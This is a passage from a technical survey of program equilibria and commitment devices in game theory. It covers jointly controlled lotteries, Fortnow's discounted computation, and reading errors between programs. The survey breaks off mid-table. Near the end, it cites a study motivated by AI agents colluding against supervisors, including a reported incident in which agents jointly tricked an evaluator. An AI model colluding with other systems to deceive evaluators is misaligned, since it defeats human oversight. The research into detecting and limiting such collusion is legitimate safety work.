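Kalai and colleagues model how players bind themselves with commitment devices, which can be programs, lawyers or newspaper advertisements. Player 1 chooses a device d₁ from a set D₁, and player 2 chooses d₂ from D₂. A *response function* R maps each pair of devices to a pair of actions, and the players get the base game's payoffs for R(d₁, d₂). The two sets and R together form a *device space*.

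A device in this model always selects a definite action, whereas Tennenholtz's programs can output probabilities. But the players may randomise when they choose their devices.

A device space is *voluntary* if each player can also play the base game without committing. For every action, the player must have a *neutral device* with two properties:

- It takes that action whatever device the other player has chosen.
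- Each of the other player's devices responds in the same way to all of the player's neutral devices.

The second property keeps an uncommitted player's action private. Column's device may react to the fact that Row hasn't committed, but not to whether she will fight.

Voluntary devices also guarantee each player at least their minimax value in a two-player equilibrium. Suppose Row is getting less than hers. Column's devices respond the same way to all of her neutral devices, so he plays the same mixture of actions against each of them. She would then gain by switching to the neutral device that plays her best reply to that mixture.

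### A lottery that neither player can bias

The *commitment folk theorem* of Kalai and colleagues states that every finite two-player game has a voluntary device space whose equilibria yield the payoffs of every individually rational correlated strategy. The same device space works for all of these agreements. They prove it by constructing devices with three parts:

1. a correlated strategy x, or a blank;
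2. a number r between 0 and 1;
3. a fall-back action s.

If both players submit the same correlated strategy, the response function adds their numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to select the outcome. If the correlated strategies differ, or if either player leaves theirs blank, both players take their fall-back actions.

The response function turns a number into an outcome by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability in x. For the fair lottery in fight-or-relinquish, Row fights and Column relinquishes if the number falls in the first half, and they swap roles if it falls in the second half. If Row submits 0.83 and Column submits 0.46, the sum is 1.29 and its fractional part is 0.29, so Row fights and gets 10.

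In the equilibrium, both players submit the agreed x and draw their numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They draw their fall-back actions independently of these numbers, using the strategy that holds the other player to the minimax value. In this game, that strategy is to fight.

Row cannot bias the lottery by choosing her number carefully. If we mark the numbers from 0 to 1 around a circle, Column's number is equally likely to land anywhere on it, and adding Row's number only rotates the circle. The fractional part of the sum is therefore equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, whether Row draws her number at random or always submits 0.83. A draw of this kind is called a *jointly controlled lottery*. Kalai and colleagues take the idea from Aumann and Michael Maschler, and from Manuel Blum's work on flipping a coin by telephone.

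Each player protects themselves by choosing their own number at random. If Column always submitted 0.46, Row could win every time by submitting 0.6, which would make the fractional part of the sum 0.06.

If Row instead submits a different correlated strategy or leaves that part blank, both players take their fall-back actions. Column drew his from the punishing strategy, so Row gets at most her minimax value of 2. If she changes only her fall-back action, the outcome stays the same because the correlated strategies still match. So she can't gain by changing any part of her device, and neither can Column.

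The device space is voluntary because a player can avoid committing by leaving the first part blank and entering any action as the fall-back. The other player's device then takes its own fall-back action, whichever action the uncommitted player has chosen.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version from 2007 by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, points out that building this device space requires knowing only the players' actions, not their payoffs. An outsider who didn't know what the players wanted could therefore supply it.

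Players could also put such a lottery into a contract. Kalai and colleagues consider two people deciding who gets an indivisible item. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both insist or both yield, each gets 0. Each player signs a contract and attaches a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. Under the contract, player 1 insists and player 2 yields if the numbers match, and otherwise player 2 insists and player 1 yields. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other player writes, and the players don't need a mediator to toss a coin.

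The envelopes must stay sealed until both players have chosen, because a player who saw the other's number could choose the winning reply. Kalai and colleagues suggest replacing the envelopes with cryptography. Each player openly submits a large number that is the product of two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly work out how many prime factors it has, but the player who constructed it can easily reveal them later. The contract would also have to specify what happens if a player refuses to reveal them.

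### Randomising before or after the programs read each other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) distinguishes a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a single program, from a *mixed program equilibrium*, in which players may choose their programs at random. Tennenholtz studies only the first kind, although his programs can output probabilities. Kalai and colleagues let players choose at random among devices that output definite actions.

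The timing of the random draws explains why only the second method produces correlated outcomes. Row and Column each draw a number before submitting a device, and the number is part of the device, so each device can respond to the other's number. Both devices can therefore base their actions on the result of the same lottery. Tennenholtz's computer draws the actions after the programs have finished, so neither program can respond to the other's draw.

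Fortnow (2008) remarks in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that the same technique would give a similar result in Tennenholtz's model if players could randomise over programs. But the technique would need a richer language than Tennenholtz's, whose programs can't read a number inside a program's text. If two players drew different numbers, their programs' texts would differ, and neither program could tell whether the other player had deviated or only drawn a different number.

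Randomising beforehand creates a problem when the *punishment* has to be random. Kalai and colleagues show this with a variant of fight-or-relinquish in which there are two styles of fighting. The trend setter wants the styles to differ, and the copier wants them to match:

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
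| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

(They give 3⅛ as the best equal payoff for Tennenholtz's programs in this game too. It is actually slightly higher, about 3.14, which the players reach if the trend setter uses only style A and fights 59% of the time, while the copier uses only style B and fights 67% of the time.)

To hold the trend setter to her minimax value of 2, the copier must choose each style with probability 1/2. His device can't randomise, so he has to toss a coin himself and then submit either a device that punishes with style A or one that punishes with style B. If the trend setter's device can read his, it can choose the style his doesn't, and she gets 3.

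This is no reason for her to break an agreement that gives her 5. But suppose she wins the agreed lottery only a quarter of the time, so that she gets 2.5 and the copier gets 7.5. This outcome is individually rational, yet she would rather deviate and get 3.

The proof avoids the problem by using a device space that contains no device that reacts to the other player's fall-back action. Kalai and colleagues say they excluded such devices to keep the proof simple, and that a player could instead choose a device that punishes any device that reacts to the punishing action.

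For programs that read each other's whole text, combining both kinds of randomisation seems more natural. Each player writes a random number into the program for the lottery. As in Tennenholtz's construction, a program outputs the punishing probabilities if the other program's text differs from its own in anything but the number, so the deviator can't read the punishing action. Kalai and colleagues do see an advantage in players randomising beforehand, because tossing a coin in one's head may be easier than building a device that randomises.

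Cooper and colleagues give all programs a shared random sequence from an external source, and each program also has private random numbers. If a program uses its private numbers in a simulation that determines the other programs' actions, those programs receive only a marker that it randomised privately, not the action it chose. The equilibrium programs punish private randomisation in these simulations, so no program gains by it.

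### More players, and finitely many devices

Kalai and colleagues sketch how to extend their theorem to more than two players. If everyone submits the same correlated strategy, the players can use the fractional part of the sum of all their numbers to pick the outcome. A single player still can't bias it, because the others' numbers are random. If one player deviates, the others can use a jointly controlled lottery to coordinate the punishment.

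In the three-player game from the previous section, players 1 and 2 can therefore both play H or both play T, depending on their two numbers. If player 3's device can't react to these numbers, the other two can hold her to ½ instead of the ¾ she gets when they randomise separately. An agreement that gives her 0.6 is then an equilibrium. Declining to commit wouldn't help her, because a neutral device keeps only her own action private and the other two can still coordinate. The result therefore counts a payoff as individually rational if it gives each player at least what the others could hold them to by *correlated* punishment.

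This depends on player 3 being unable to read the punishers' lottery, because a shared coin doesn't help them if she can read it. The 2007 version leaves open whether every device should be visible to all the others or whether a group of players should be allowed devices that only its own members' devices can read, since the two options lead to different sets of equilibrium payoffs.

The two-player proof uses infinitely many devices, because the numbers and probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. A second theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows that finitely many devices are enough if every probability in the correlated strategy is a multiple of 1/n for a fixed whole number n. The players then draw their numbers from 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. With n = 2, this gives the same lottery as the sealed envelopes.

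In fight-or-relinquish, each player needs 44 devices when n = 2. There are ten correlated strategies with probabilities of 0, ½ or 1, plus the blank, and each can be combined with either of two numbers and either of two fall-back actions. With n = 100, there are about 35 million devices. However, a player can specify a device with a few digits, and the time needed to compute the outcome grows only as a power of log n.

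Their third theorem shows that a finite device space can almost never support *every* individually rational correlated strategy exactly. For games whose payoffs are rational numbers, it can do so only if the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides.

Supporting every point on a sloping side takes infinitely many devices, as fight-or-relinquish shows. On its side from (2, 8) to (8, 2), the payoffs add up to 10. An equilibrium on this side can use only devices that produce outcomes worth 10 in total, so with these devices, one player's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, all equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs. A finite device space contains only finitely many combinations of devices, so it can support only finitely many of the side's infinitely many points. A similar argument works for sides that slope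 upwards. The prisoner's dilemma also has sloping sides, so it needs infinitely many devices too.

### Fortnow's lower bound on payoffs

Fortnow applies the lottery to programs written in any general-purpose programming language. His programs can't randomise, but the players can choose them at random. Each player draws a string of n zeros and ones, with every string equally likely, and writes it into a program that works as follows:

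- If the other program has the agreed form, read its string and compare it with your own, position by position. Write 0 where the digits agree and 1 where they differ. Use the resulting string to look up the outcome in an agreed table, and play your part of it.
- Otherwise, run the other program to find out which action it will take, and reply with the action that hurts its owner most.

The first instruction produces a jointly controlled lottery. If Row's string is random, so is the combined string, whatever Column's string is. Column's program can read Row's string, but Column had to choose his own string before seeing hers. If he submits a program that reads Row's string and then does not relinquish when he loses the lottery, that program lacks the agreed form, and Row's program punishes him.

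This punishment can leave a player with less than her minimax value. In the game with two styles of fighting, suppose the trend setter deviates by submitting a program that chooses style A. The copier's program runs it and chooses style A too, so she gets 1. Style B also gets her 1, and relinquishing gets her 0. Tossing a coin to decide which program to submit doesn't help, because the copier's program runs whichever one she submits. A program that never finishes gets her nothing.

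Fortnow calls his bound the "pure minimax", but his printed formulas pair each player's bound with the other player's payoffs. The bound that his proof supports is

wᵢ = max over aᵢ of [min over aⱼ of uᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ)],

where both players choose single actions. This is the maximin payoff from Bastianello and Ismail's folk theorem. "Pure minimax" more often means the reverse order, in which the punisher commits to a single action and the deviator replies to it. In the game with two styles, the trend setter's bound depends on what each side knows:

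| What the punisher can do | Trend setter's bound | Where this bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one action, to which she replies | 3 | Peters and Szentes's contracts without randomisation |
| Randomise, with a result she can't see | 2 | Tennenholtz; Kalai and colleagues |
| Learn her action before replying | 1 | Fortnow; Bastianello and Ismail |

Fortnow's theorem therefore covers agreements that the commitment folk theorem does not. Suppose the lottery lets the trend setter win only 15% of the time, which gives her 1.5 and the copier 8.5. With voluntary devices, she would refuse to commit and would instead choose between the styles at random, which would get her at least 2. In Fortnow's model, any program that departs from the agreement gets her at most 1, so she accepts.

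The bound is this low because players in Fortnow's model can't hide an action. Kalai and colleagues give players neutral devices, and Tennenholtz lets their programs output probabilities. If Fortnow's programs could also toss a coin after they had finished running, the trend setter could submit one that chose each style half the time, and the copier's program couldn't hold her below 2. The appropriate bound for real programs therefore depends on whether they can use random numbers that the other programs can't read or predict.

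Fortnow's theorem also assumes that no payoff in the base game is negative, and it achieves the agreed payoffs only to within an arbitrarily small margin ε > 0. The payoffs are approximate because there are more correlated strategies than programs and because computation slightly reduces a player's payoff in his model.

Because of this cost, each player must also be able to get more than their bound in at least one outcome. Fortnow gives an example where this condition fails:

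| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

A fair lottery between (U, L) and (D, R) would give the players expected payoffs of 1 and 3. But Row can get 1, the most any outcome gives her, by playing U immediately, without taking time to read Column's program or work out the lottery. Fortnow shows that no program equilibrium in his model has payoffs close to (1, 3).

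## Making every combination of programs produce an outcome

Fortnow discounts payoffs for computing time because his programs can run forever. A game must have a payoff for every combination of choices, but a program that never stops produces no action, so there is no payoff to look up in the base game's table.

This happens even with very simple programs. A *mimic* runs the other player's program to see what it does against the mimic, and then takes the same action. It cooperates with "always C" and defects against "always D". But if both players submit a mimic, Row's program starts by running Column's, which starts by running Row's, and so on, so neither ever chooses an action. When two players promised to match each other's actions, two outcomes were consistent with their promises, but two mimics produce no outcome because a program has to compute its answer step by step.

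A referee can't solve this by rejecting such pairs in advance. Suppose some test could always tell whether one program stops when it plays another. A player could then write a program that applies the test to itself and its opponent, runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop, and stops and defects if the test predicts that it will run forever. The test is wrong about this program either way. This is a version of Turing's argument from 1936.

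Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't stop, and compare a player's program only with alternatives that stop when run against the other players' programs. On its own, this rule would make absurd agreements stable. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the texts match, defect as player 1 and cooperate as player 2. If they differ, run forever." Player 2 gets 0. But any other text he submits makes player 1's program run forever, so none of his alternatives count, and the two programs are in equilibrium. When they consider programs in general, Cooper and colleagues therefore add restrictions that prevent players from making their programs run forever on purpose.

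### A language without loops

Tennenholtz instead restricts the language. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that other work on contracts that respond to contracts also avoids infinite regress by limiting what players can submit. Tennenholtz's language has four commands:

- `X(i,j) := ...` stores a list of probabilities under a name.
- `DO(...)` carries out a list of probabilities and ends the program.
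- `IF ... THEN ... ELSE ...` chooses between two smaller programs by testing whether two texts, players' numbers or lists of probabilities are equal.
- `STOP` also ends the program, but only makes the text easier to read, since `DO` has already ended it.

No command returns to an earlier line or runs another program, so the computer goes through the text once, from top to bottom, and always finishes. A program could still reach its end without choosing an action, so Tennenholtz requires every branch to lead to a `DO` with a definite list of probabilities. Following each branch is an easy way to check this.

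In a two-player game, such a program can test only which player submitted it and whether the two texts match. However long it is, it amounts to four lists of probabilities, one for each player if the texts match and one for each if they differ. This is enough for Tennenholtz's theorem, but the language can't express a mimic, FairBot, or even a program that counts characters.

Tennenholtz says that players could use other languages if every program had to reach a `DO` whatever the other players submit. However, no procedure can check this requirement for every program in a general-purpose language.

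### Texts that are not programs

A player might also submit a text that breaks the rules of the language. Tennenholtz gives this player a payoff below every outcome of the base game, and gives the other players payoffs above every outcome. (The inequality he prints for the offending player points the wrong way. Taken literally, it would pay more than 5 for submitting nonsense in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation would not be an equilibrium.)

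His theorem doesn't need such extreme payoffs. The bonus for the other players doesn't affect the equilibrium, because a player considering a deviation looks only at her own payoff. The penalty only has to ensure that she gets no more than the agreement gives her. If submitting nonsense gave a payoff of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, two clique programs would still be in equilibrium at 3 each, but the unequal bargain that gives player 2 only 1.5 would no longer be an equilibrium.

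Assigning an arbitrary action to anyone who submits a malformed program would be enough. The other programs would detect that its text differs from their own and punish the player who submitted it, who would get at most the minimax value. The extreme penalty also ensures that submitting a malformed program is never worthwhile, whatever the others do, so Tennenholtz can ignore such programs from then on.

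### Default actions

Rubinstein's default actions solve the same problem for programs that run forever. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld likewise treats a program that runs forever as taking a default action, such as defecting. With defection as the default, two mimics get 1 each. They are not in equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by submitting "always C" instead.

If the default were cooperation, two mimics would get 3 each. They would also be in equilibrium, because against a mimic a player gets 3 by cooperating, 1 by defecting, and something in between by randomising. Whether mimics sustain cooperation therefore depends on the default. Clique programs cooperate under either default, since they never run each other.

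A default action can also protect a deviator from punishment. In the game with two styles of fighting, Fortnow's punishing program runs the trend setter's program and chooses the same style, which leaves her with a payoff of 1. If running forever counted as style A for her and style B for the copier, she could submit a program that never halts. The copier's program would never finish running it, so both defaults would apply and she would get 3.

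No computer can apply such a convention exactly, because none can always distinguish an endless program from a slow one. In practice, the referee would have to set a time limit. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two FairBots still cooperate if they search only for proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters.

### Charging for running time

A strict time limit treats programs that finish just before and just after the deadline very differently. In his blog post *Discounted Time* (2008), Fortnow objects that someone who is happy with an answer after an hour wouldn't be miserable if it took 61 minutes. He proposes reducing the value of an answer gradually the longer it takes, as economists do with money that arrives later.

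In his program game, if player 1's program takes t steps and the programs choose actions a₁ and a₂, player 1 gets

δᵗ · u₁(a₁, a₂),

where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate, a payoff of 3 shrinks as follows:

| Steps | Payoff |
|---|---|
| a million | 2.999997 |
| a billion | 2.997 |
| a trillion | 1.10 |
| ten trillion | 0.0001 |

The payoff approaches 0 as the number of steps grows, and Fortnow gives 0 to a player whose program never stops. If only one program stops, its player gets the highest payoff its action could have earned, reduced for the time the program took. "Always D" earns almost 5 against an endless program, while two mimics earn 0 each. Two clique programs are in equilibrium as long as they need fewer than about 1.1 trillion steps to compare their texts. If they need more, each player would do better to defect immediately and get 1.

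Fortnow's model gives a player 0 if their program never stops, which only works if 0 is a bad payoff. Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma normally makes no difference to how people should play it. But mutual cooperation would then be worth −1 to each player, and a player could get 0 by submitting a program that never stops. This is why Fortnow requires payoffs that are not negative.

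In return, Fortnow's players can use any program, and some games gain an equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number. The player with the higher number wins 100, and they split it if the numbers are equal. The ordinary game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always name a number large enough to win almost every time. In Fortnow's version, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the other program has the agreed form. Otherwise, it runs the other program and names a number one higher than that program's output. Each player gets slightly less than 50. A player who deviates gets 0, because her program either names the lower number or never stops.

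Lowering payoffs for computation time also changes which strategies are best. In Fortnow's chess example, a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. If perfect play requires searching every possible game, the search takes so long that even a win ends up worth less than resigning immediately, so perfect play is no longer an equilibrium. Fortnow thinks a limited search would be closer to how people and computers really play, but he expects the exact equilibrium to be extremely hard to find. It may not even exist, since Halpern and Pass (2014) show in *Algorithmic Rationality* that games in which computation lowers players' payoffs can lack a Nash equilibrium.

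### Contracts that have a value nobody can compute

Peters and Szentes avoid the problem by allowing any contract that can be defined in arithmetic, rather than only machines that always stop, a restriction they consider arbitrary. Every statement of arithmetic is either true or false, so a contract can prescribe an action even if no computation would find that action.

For example, a player could sign this contract:

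"Cooperate if the other player's text, run as a program, ever stops. Otherwise defect."

This contract prescribes exactly one action for every text, but no program can compute that action in all cases. Peters and Szentes want players to be able to deduce from the signed contracts what they have to do, but their definition doesn't guarantee this, as the contract shows. Their equilibrium contracts avoid the problem because they only compare codes.

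No definable contract can mimic every other contract, because the other player could sign one that does the opposite of whatever the mimic does in response. The same argument applies to any general-purpose language restricted to programs that always stop.

Since every text has a code, a contract fixes its own player's action even if the other player signs a text that prescribes no action. But the other player still needs an action, and it may be impossible to recognise such texts. For example, if s is a statement of arithmetic, the text "The action is C, and s" prescribes cooperation if s is true and nothing if s is false, so telling whether it prescribes an action requires deciding whether s is true.

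### Probabilities with finitely many digits

Tennenholtz's grammar allows any real number as a probability, but he notes that a computer using k binary digits can represent a probability only to within 2⁻ᵏ.

Rounding usually shifts the payoffs only slightly. If the agreement gives every player clearly more than their minimax value, a player who deviates still loses more than they gain, so the equilibrium is exact. Fortnow likewise stresses that his equilibria are exact, although their payoffs only approximate the intended ones.

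The exception is an agreement that leaves a player at or very near the minimax value. In the unequal bargain in the prisoner's dilemma, rounding the agreed probability in the other direction restored the equilibrium. Changing the direction may not help if the punishment itself needs rounding. In the game where Row wins 2 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails, Column holds her to 2/3 by showing heads with probability 1/3. With eight binary digits, his best choice is 85/256. Row then gets 170/256 from heads and 171/256 from tails, so she can get about 0.668, slightly more than 2/3.

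An agreement that gives Row 0.67 is still an exact equilibrium. One that gives her exactly 2/3 becomes an *approximate* equilibrium, in which she can gain a small amount by deviating, in this case 1/768. Using more digits shrinks the gain but never removes it, because 1/3 can't be written exactly with a finite number of binary digits.

A computer can output heads with probability exactly 1/3 by tossing two fair coins. It outputs heads if both land heads, outputs tails if they differ, and tosses again if both land tails. No fixed number of tosses is certain to be enough, so the computer stops with probability 1 but isn't guaranteed to stop. The simulating programs of Cooper and colleagues have a similar problem, because they check whether a random real number is less than ε, which could take arbitrarily many digits. Cooper and colleagues assume that this check takes no time. Oesterheld avoids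 the problem by setting ε to 2⁻ⁿ, so his program only has to check whether the first n random binary digits are all 0.

### Which half of the folk theorem depends on the rules

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof compare a few texts, look up a list of probabilities and stop. They can be written in the loop-free language, they finish quickly whatever the other players submit, and arithmetic formulas can make the same comparisons. So the players can reach every individually rational payoff by independent mixing as long as nobody gains by submitting an endless or malformed text. Default actions meet this condition because the punishers never run the deviator's program, so they can always punish. Charging for time also meets it if the charge is small enough, no payoff is negative and every player gets strictly more than the minimax value.

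The converse, that no equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax value, depends more on which programs are allowed. In the loop-free language, it holds because the other players' programs respond in the same way to any new text a deviator submits. If programs are more powerful but always stop, a deviator's program can run the others' programs and choose the best reply. This argument fails if programs can run forever, because the deviator's program and the others may keep running each other without stopping.

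For definable contracts, Peters and Szentes prove the converse with a contract that looks up the others' response in a table. If each player has finitely many actions, a formula can list the whole table. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) extends the result to firms whose contracts also respond to messages from customers. The table may then be infinite, in which case it might not be definable. The proof avoids this problem by using the fact that each firm still has only finitely many actions.

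Szentes describes Tennenholtz's programs as Turing machines, but the programs are loop-free. For Turing machines, the converse would depend on what happens when a machine doesn't stop.

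## Reading, commitment and the choice among equilibria

Whatever programming language the players use, Tennenholtz's theorem assumes that each program receives the text of the program it will run against and reads it correctly. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem only identifies which outcomes can be stable, not which one the players should expect.

### Showing one program and running another

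Suppose Column shows Row's program a copy of the clique program but runs "always D". Row's program finds a match and cooperates, so Column gets 5. If Row can do the same, both defect and get 1. The players do no better if they can replace their programs after the comparison.

In Tennenholtz's set-up, a player can't publish one program and run another, because one computer holds both players' files, compares them and runs them. Kalai and colleagues mention other arrangements that could serve the same purpose elsewhere. A player can give an agent an irrevocable instruction, sign a legal contract, or advertise in a newspaper that checks whether the advertisement leads to a definite price. Each of these relies on an outsider, such as the agent, a court or the newspaper. Publishing a program's source code is not enough, because readers also need evidence that the published program is the one that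 will run.

Cooperation can survive if an inspector catches only some of the swaps. Suppose the inspector checks the programs before play and detects a swap with probability r, in which case Row's program defects. By swapping, Column expects

5(1 − r) + 1 · r = 5 − 4r,

compared with 3 if he is honest. He therefore has no reason to swap if r is at least ½. If the inspector arrives only after play, Row has already cooperated, so the inspector has to impose a fine. The expected fine must be at least 2, Column's gain from swapping. An inspector who catches one swap in ten would have to charge at least 20, in the same units as the payoffs.

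A player has *undetectable deviations* if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent and takes whatever action she wants. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies two players who choose from a finite set of programs. It proves that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria without randomisation produce exactly the outcomes of the base game's Nash equilibria without randomisation. This is because such a replacement changes a player's own action but not her opponent's, just as in the base game.

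The proof also implies that one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If Row is that player, her action in equilibrium must be a best reply to Column's action, so she defects. Column would get 0 by cooperating and can get 1 by submitting "always D", so he defects too. Row therefore has a reason to make her own program verifiable, because her ability to cheat prevents mutual cooperation, which would give her 3.

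Testing a program instead of reading it leaves a similar gap. If Column only sees how Row's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Row can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Tests can deter her only if her program can't distinguish them from the real game.

Economists have disagreed about a related case, in which a player hires an agent but the opponent can't observe the agent's instructions. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that such delegation can't really change a game's equilibrium. Fershtman and Ehud Kalai argued in 1993 that it can change the payoffs drastically if we count only equilibria that meet a stricter standard called perfection.

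### Reading with errors

A computer comparing two short files hardly ever makes a mistake. Mistakes are more likely when people inspect a company's internal rules, or when a program tries to recognise a large neural network from samples of its behaviour.

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Both players submit clique programs, and each program judges correctly with probability q whether the other is a copy. The two judgements are independent. Each program then cooperates with probability q, so by the formula for independent mixing each player gets

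1 + 4q − q(1 + q) = 1 + 3q − q².

If Column switches to "always D", Row's program recognises this with probability q and defects. Otherwise it cooperates, so Column gets

5(1 − q) + 1 · q = 5 − 4q.

No other program would earn him more, because Row's program is equally likely to cooperate with any program that isn't a copy.

| Probability of a correct judgement | Keeping the clique program | Always defecting |
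|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 0.63 | 2.49 | 2.48 |
| 0.8 | 2.76 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.95 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Keeping the clique program is at least as good when q² − 7q + 4 ≤ 0, so q must be at least (7 − √33)/2, or about 0.63. A coin toss would be right half the time, so with these payoffs the programs only have to be moderately better than chance.

The lone defector's payoff matters when programs can make reading errors. If that payoff were a million, two clique programs would still be in equilibrium with perfect reading. With errors, they would have to judge correctly about 99.86% of the time to be in equilibrium.

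Mistaking a stranger for a copy also does more damage than failing to recognise a copy. Let a be the probability that a program recognises a copy, and b the probability that it accepts a different program as one. Keeping the clique program then gives an expected payoff of 1 + 3a − a², and always defecting gives 1 + 4b. If b is 0, cooperation remains an equilibrium even when the programs recognise only one copy in ten, although each player's expected payoff is then just 1.29. If the programs recognise every copy, cooperation remains an equilibrium only if b is at most ½. This is the same limit as for the inspector, since an undetected swap means accepting a different program as a copy.

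### Programs that learn only part of the text

Information about the other program can also be incomplete without being wrong. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, each program receives a *belief* instead of a text. This belief assigns probabilities to the programs that the opponent may have submitted. It depends on the opponent's actual program but need not identify it. For example, a player may be able to question an AI model without seeing its parameters, or may know only which company built it. The game reduces to the base game if the belief is the same for every opponent program, and to the ordinary program game if the belief always gives probability 1 to the right program.

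The paper's experiments use a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 3, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone cooperator gets −1. The players choose from eight programs:

- Two ignore the opponent and always cooperate or always defect.
- Four run the opponent against simple test programs. One of them, for instance, checks what the opponent does to an unconditional cooperator and does the same.
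- Two search for proofs up to a certain length. One is a version of FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. The other defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.

The clique program isn't among them. A program that receives a belief adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total is at least α, which measures the program's caution.

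Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. The experiments blur the opponent's identity in two ways. In one version, a program is hard to distinguish from others that behave similarly, and in the other from programs whose code has a similar structure. The table lists the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists:

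| Caution α | Blurred by behaviour | Blurred by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation is an equilibrium outcome if and only if transparency is at or above the threshold. Programs with α = 1 cooperate only when they are certain, so they need full transparency. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

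These numbers apply only to the eight programs and payoffs in the experiments. They also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. Two of the other programs cooperate with the FairBot version because it defects against "always D". To cooperate in return, the FairBot version needs a proof that its own search for a proof fails when it faces "always D", and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. The table assumes that none exists. If one does, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but for more cautious programs it also appears in separate lower ranges of transparency, so there is no single threshold. The paper leaves open whether more transparency always preserves the outcomes that were stable with less.

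The study was motivated by the concern that cooperation between AI agents can be harmful. Some methods of supervising AI systems have one system check another or argue against it. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both do better when neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion. The paper cites reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The experiments don't test whether those agents cooperated because of what they knew about one another. But if the results carry over to real systems, a supervisor could make collusion harder by limiting what the systems can learn about each other.

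### Programs as lists of numbers

A tiny change in one of a neural network's many numerical parameters usually makes little difference to its behaviour, so testing for an exact match is unnatural. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) let each player choose a list of numbers instead of a program text. A fixed rule turns both players' lists into action probabilities that change smoothly with the numbers.

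In the simplest version, each player chooses one number between −B and B. If Row chooses x and Column chooses y, they cooperate with probabilities

Row: σ(x + γy),  Column: σ(y + γx),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Because the payoffs are continuous and the numbers lie in a bounded range, such a game always has a Nash equilibrium if the players may choose their numbers at random.

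Todorov and colleagues then ask what happens if each player repeatedly adjusts their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Suppose both start at 0, so that each cooperates half the time. If Row raises x slightly, her own probability of cooperating rises at a rate of ¼ and Column's at a rate of γ/4. With the usual payoffs, each unit of extra cooperation costs her 1.5 if it is her own and brings her 3.5 if it is Column's. Raising x therefore pays if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, so γ must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. If T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff of mutual cooperation, P that of mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's, their general threshold is

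γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

This threshold determines only the direction of the first steps. To check whether the end point (B, B) is an equilibrium, they hold one player's number at B and vary the second player's over its whole range. If the second player's payoff never falls as that number rises to B, the end point is an equilibrium.

One of the two conditions can hold without the other. With B = 10 and γ = 0.8, two players who both start at 0 climb to 10 and get about 3 each. A small step back from there would lower a player's payoff, but jumping to −10 would raise it to about 4.3, so the end point isn't an equilibrium.

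With γ = 1.5, the end point is an equilibrium, but only because the rule leaves the players no way to defect. While Column stays at 10, Row can't choose a number that makes her likely to defect against him. If she jumps to −10, she cooperates more than 99% of the time and he defects more than 99% of the time. The rule, which the players don't choose, builds reciprocity into their behaviour. In Tennenholtz's game, by contrast, "always D" is always available, so the programs have to make defection unprofitable.

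Todorov and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small neural network learned part of the rule along with the players' numbers. It reached cooperative outcomes when it started with a coupling of 1.5, but did not do so reliably when it started without any. They assume that the rule has full access to both players' numbers and leave noisy reading to future work.

### Agreeing on cooperation but not on its terms

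Even if the programs are binding and read each other perfectly, the players can fail to cooperate because they want different agreements. Suppose they consider three programs of the kind in Tennenholtz's general proof. The first has both players cooperate. The second favors Row, who cooperates half the time while Column always cooperates, and the third reverses these roles. Each program defects against any program with a different text, so both players defect if they choose different programs.

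| | Column: even text | Column: Row's text | Column: Column's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: even text** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
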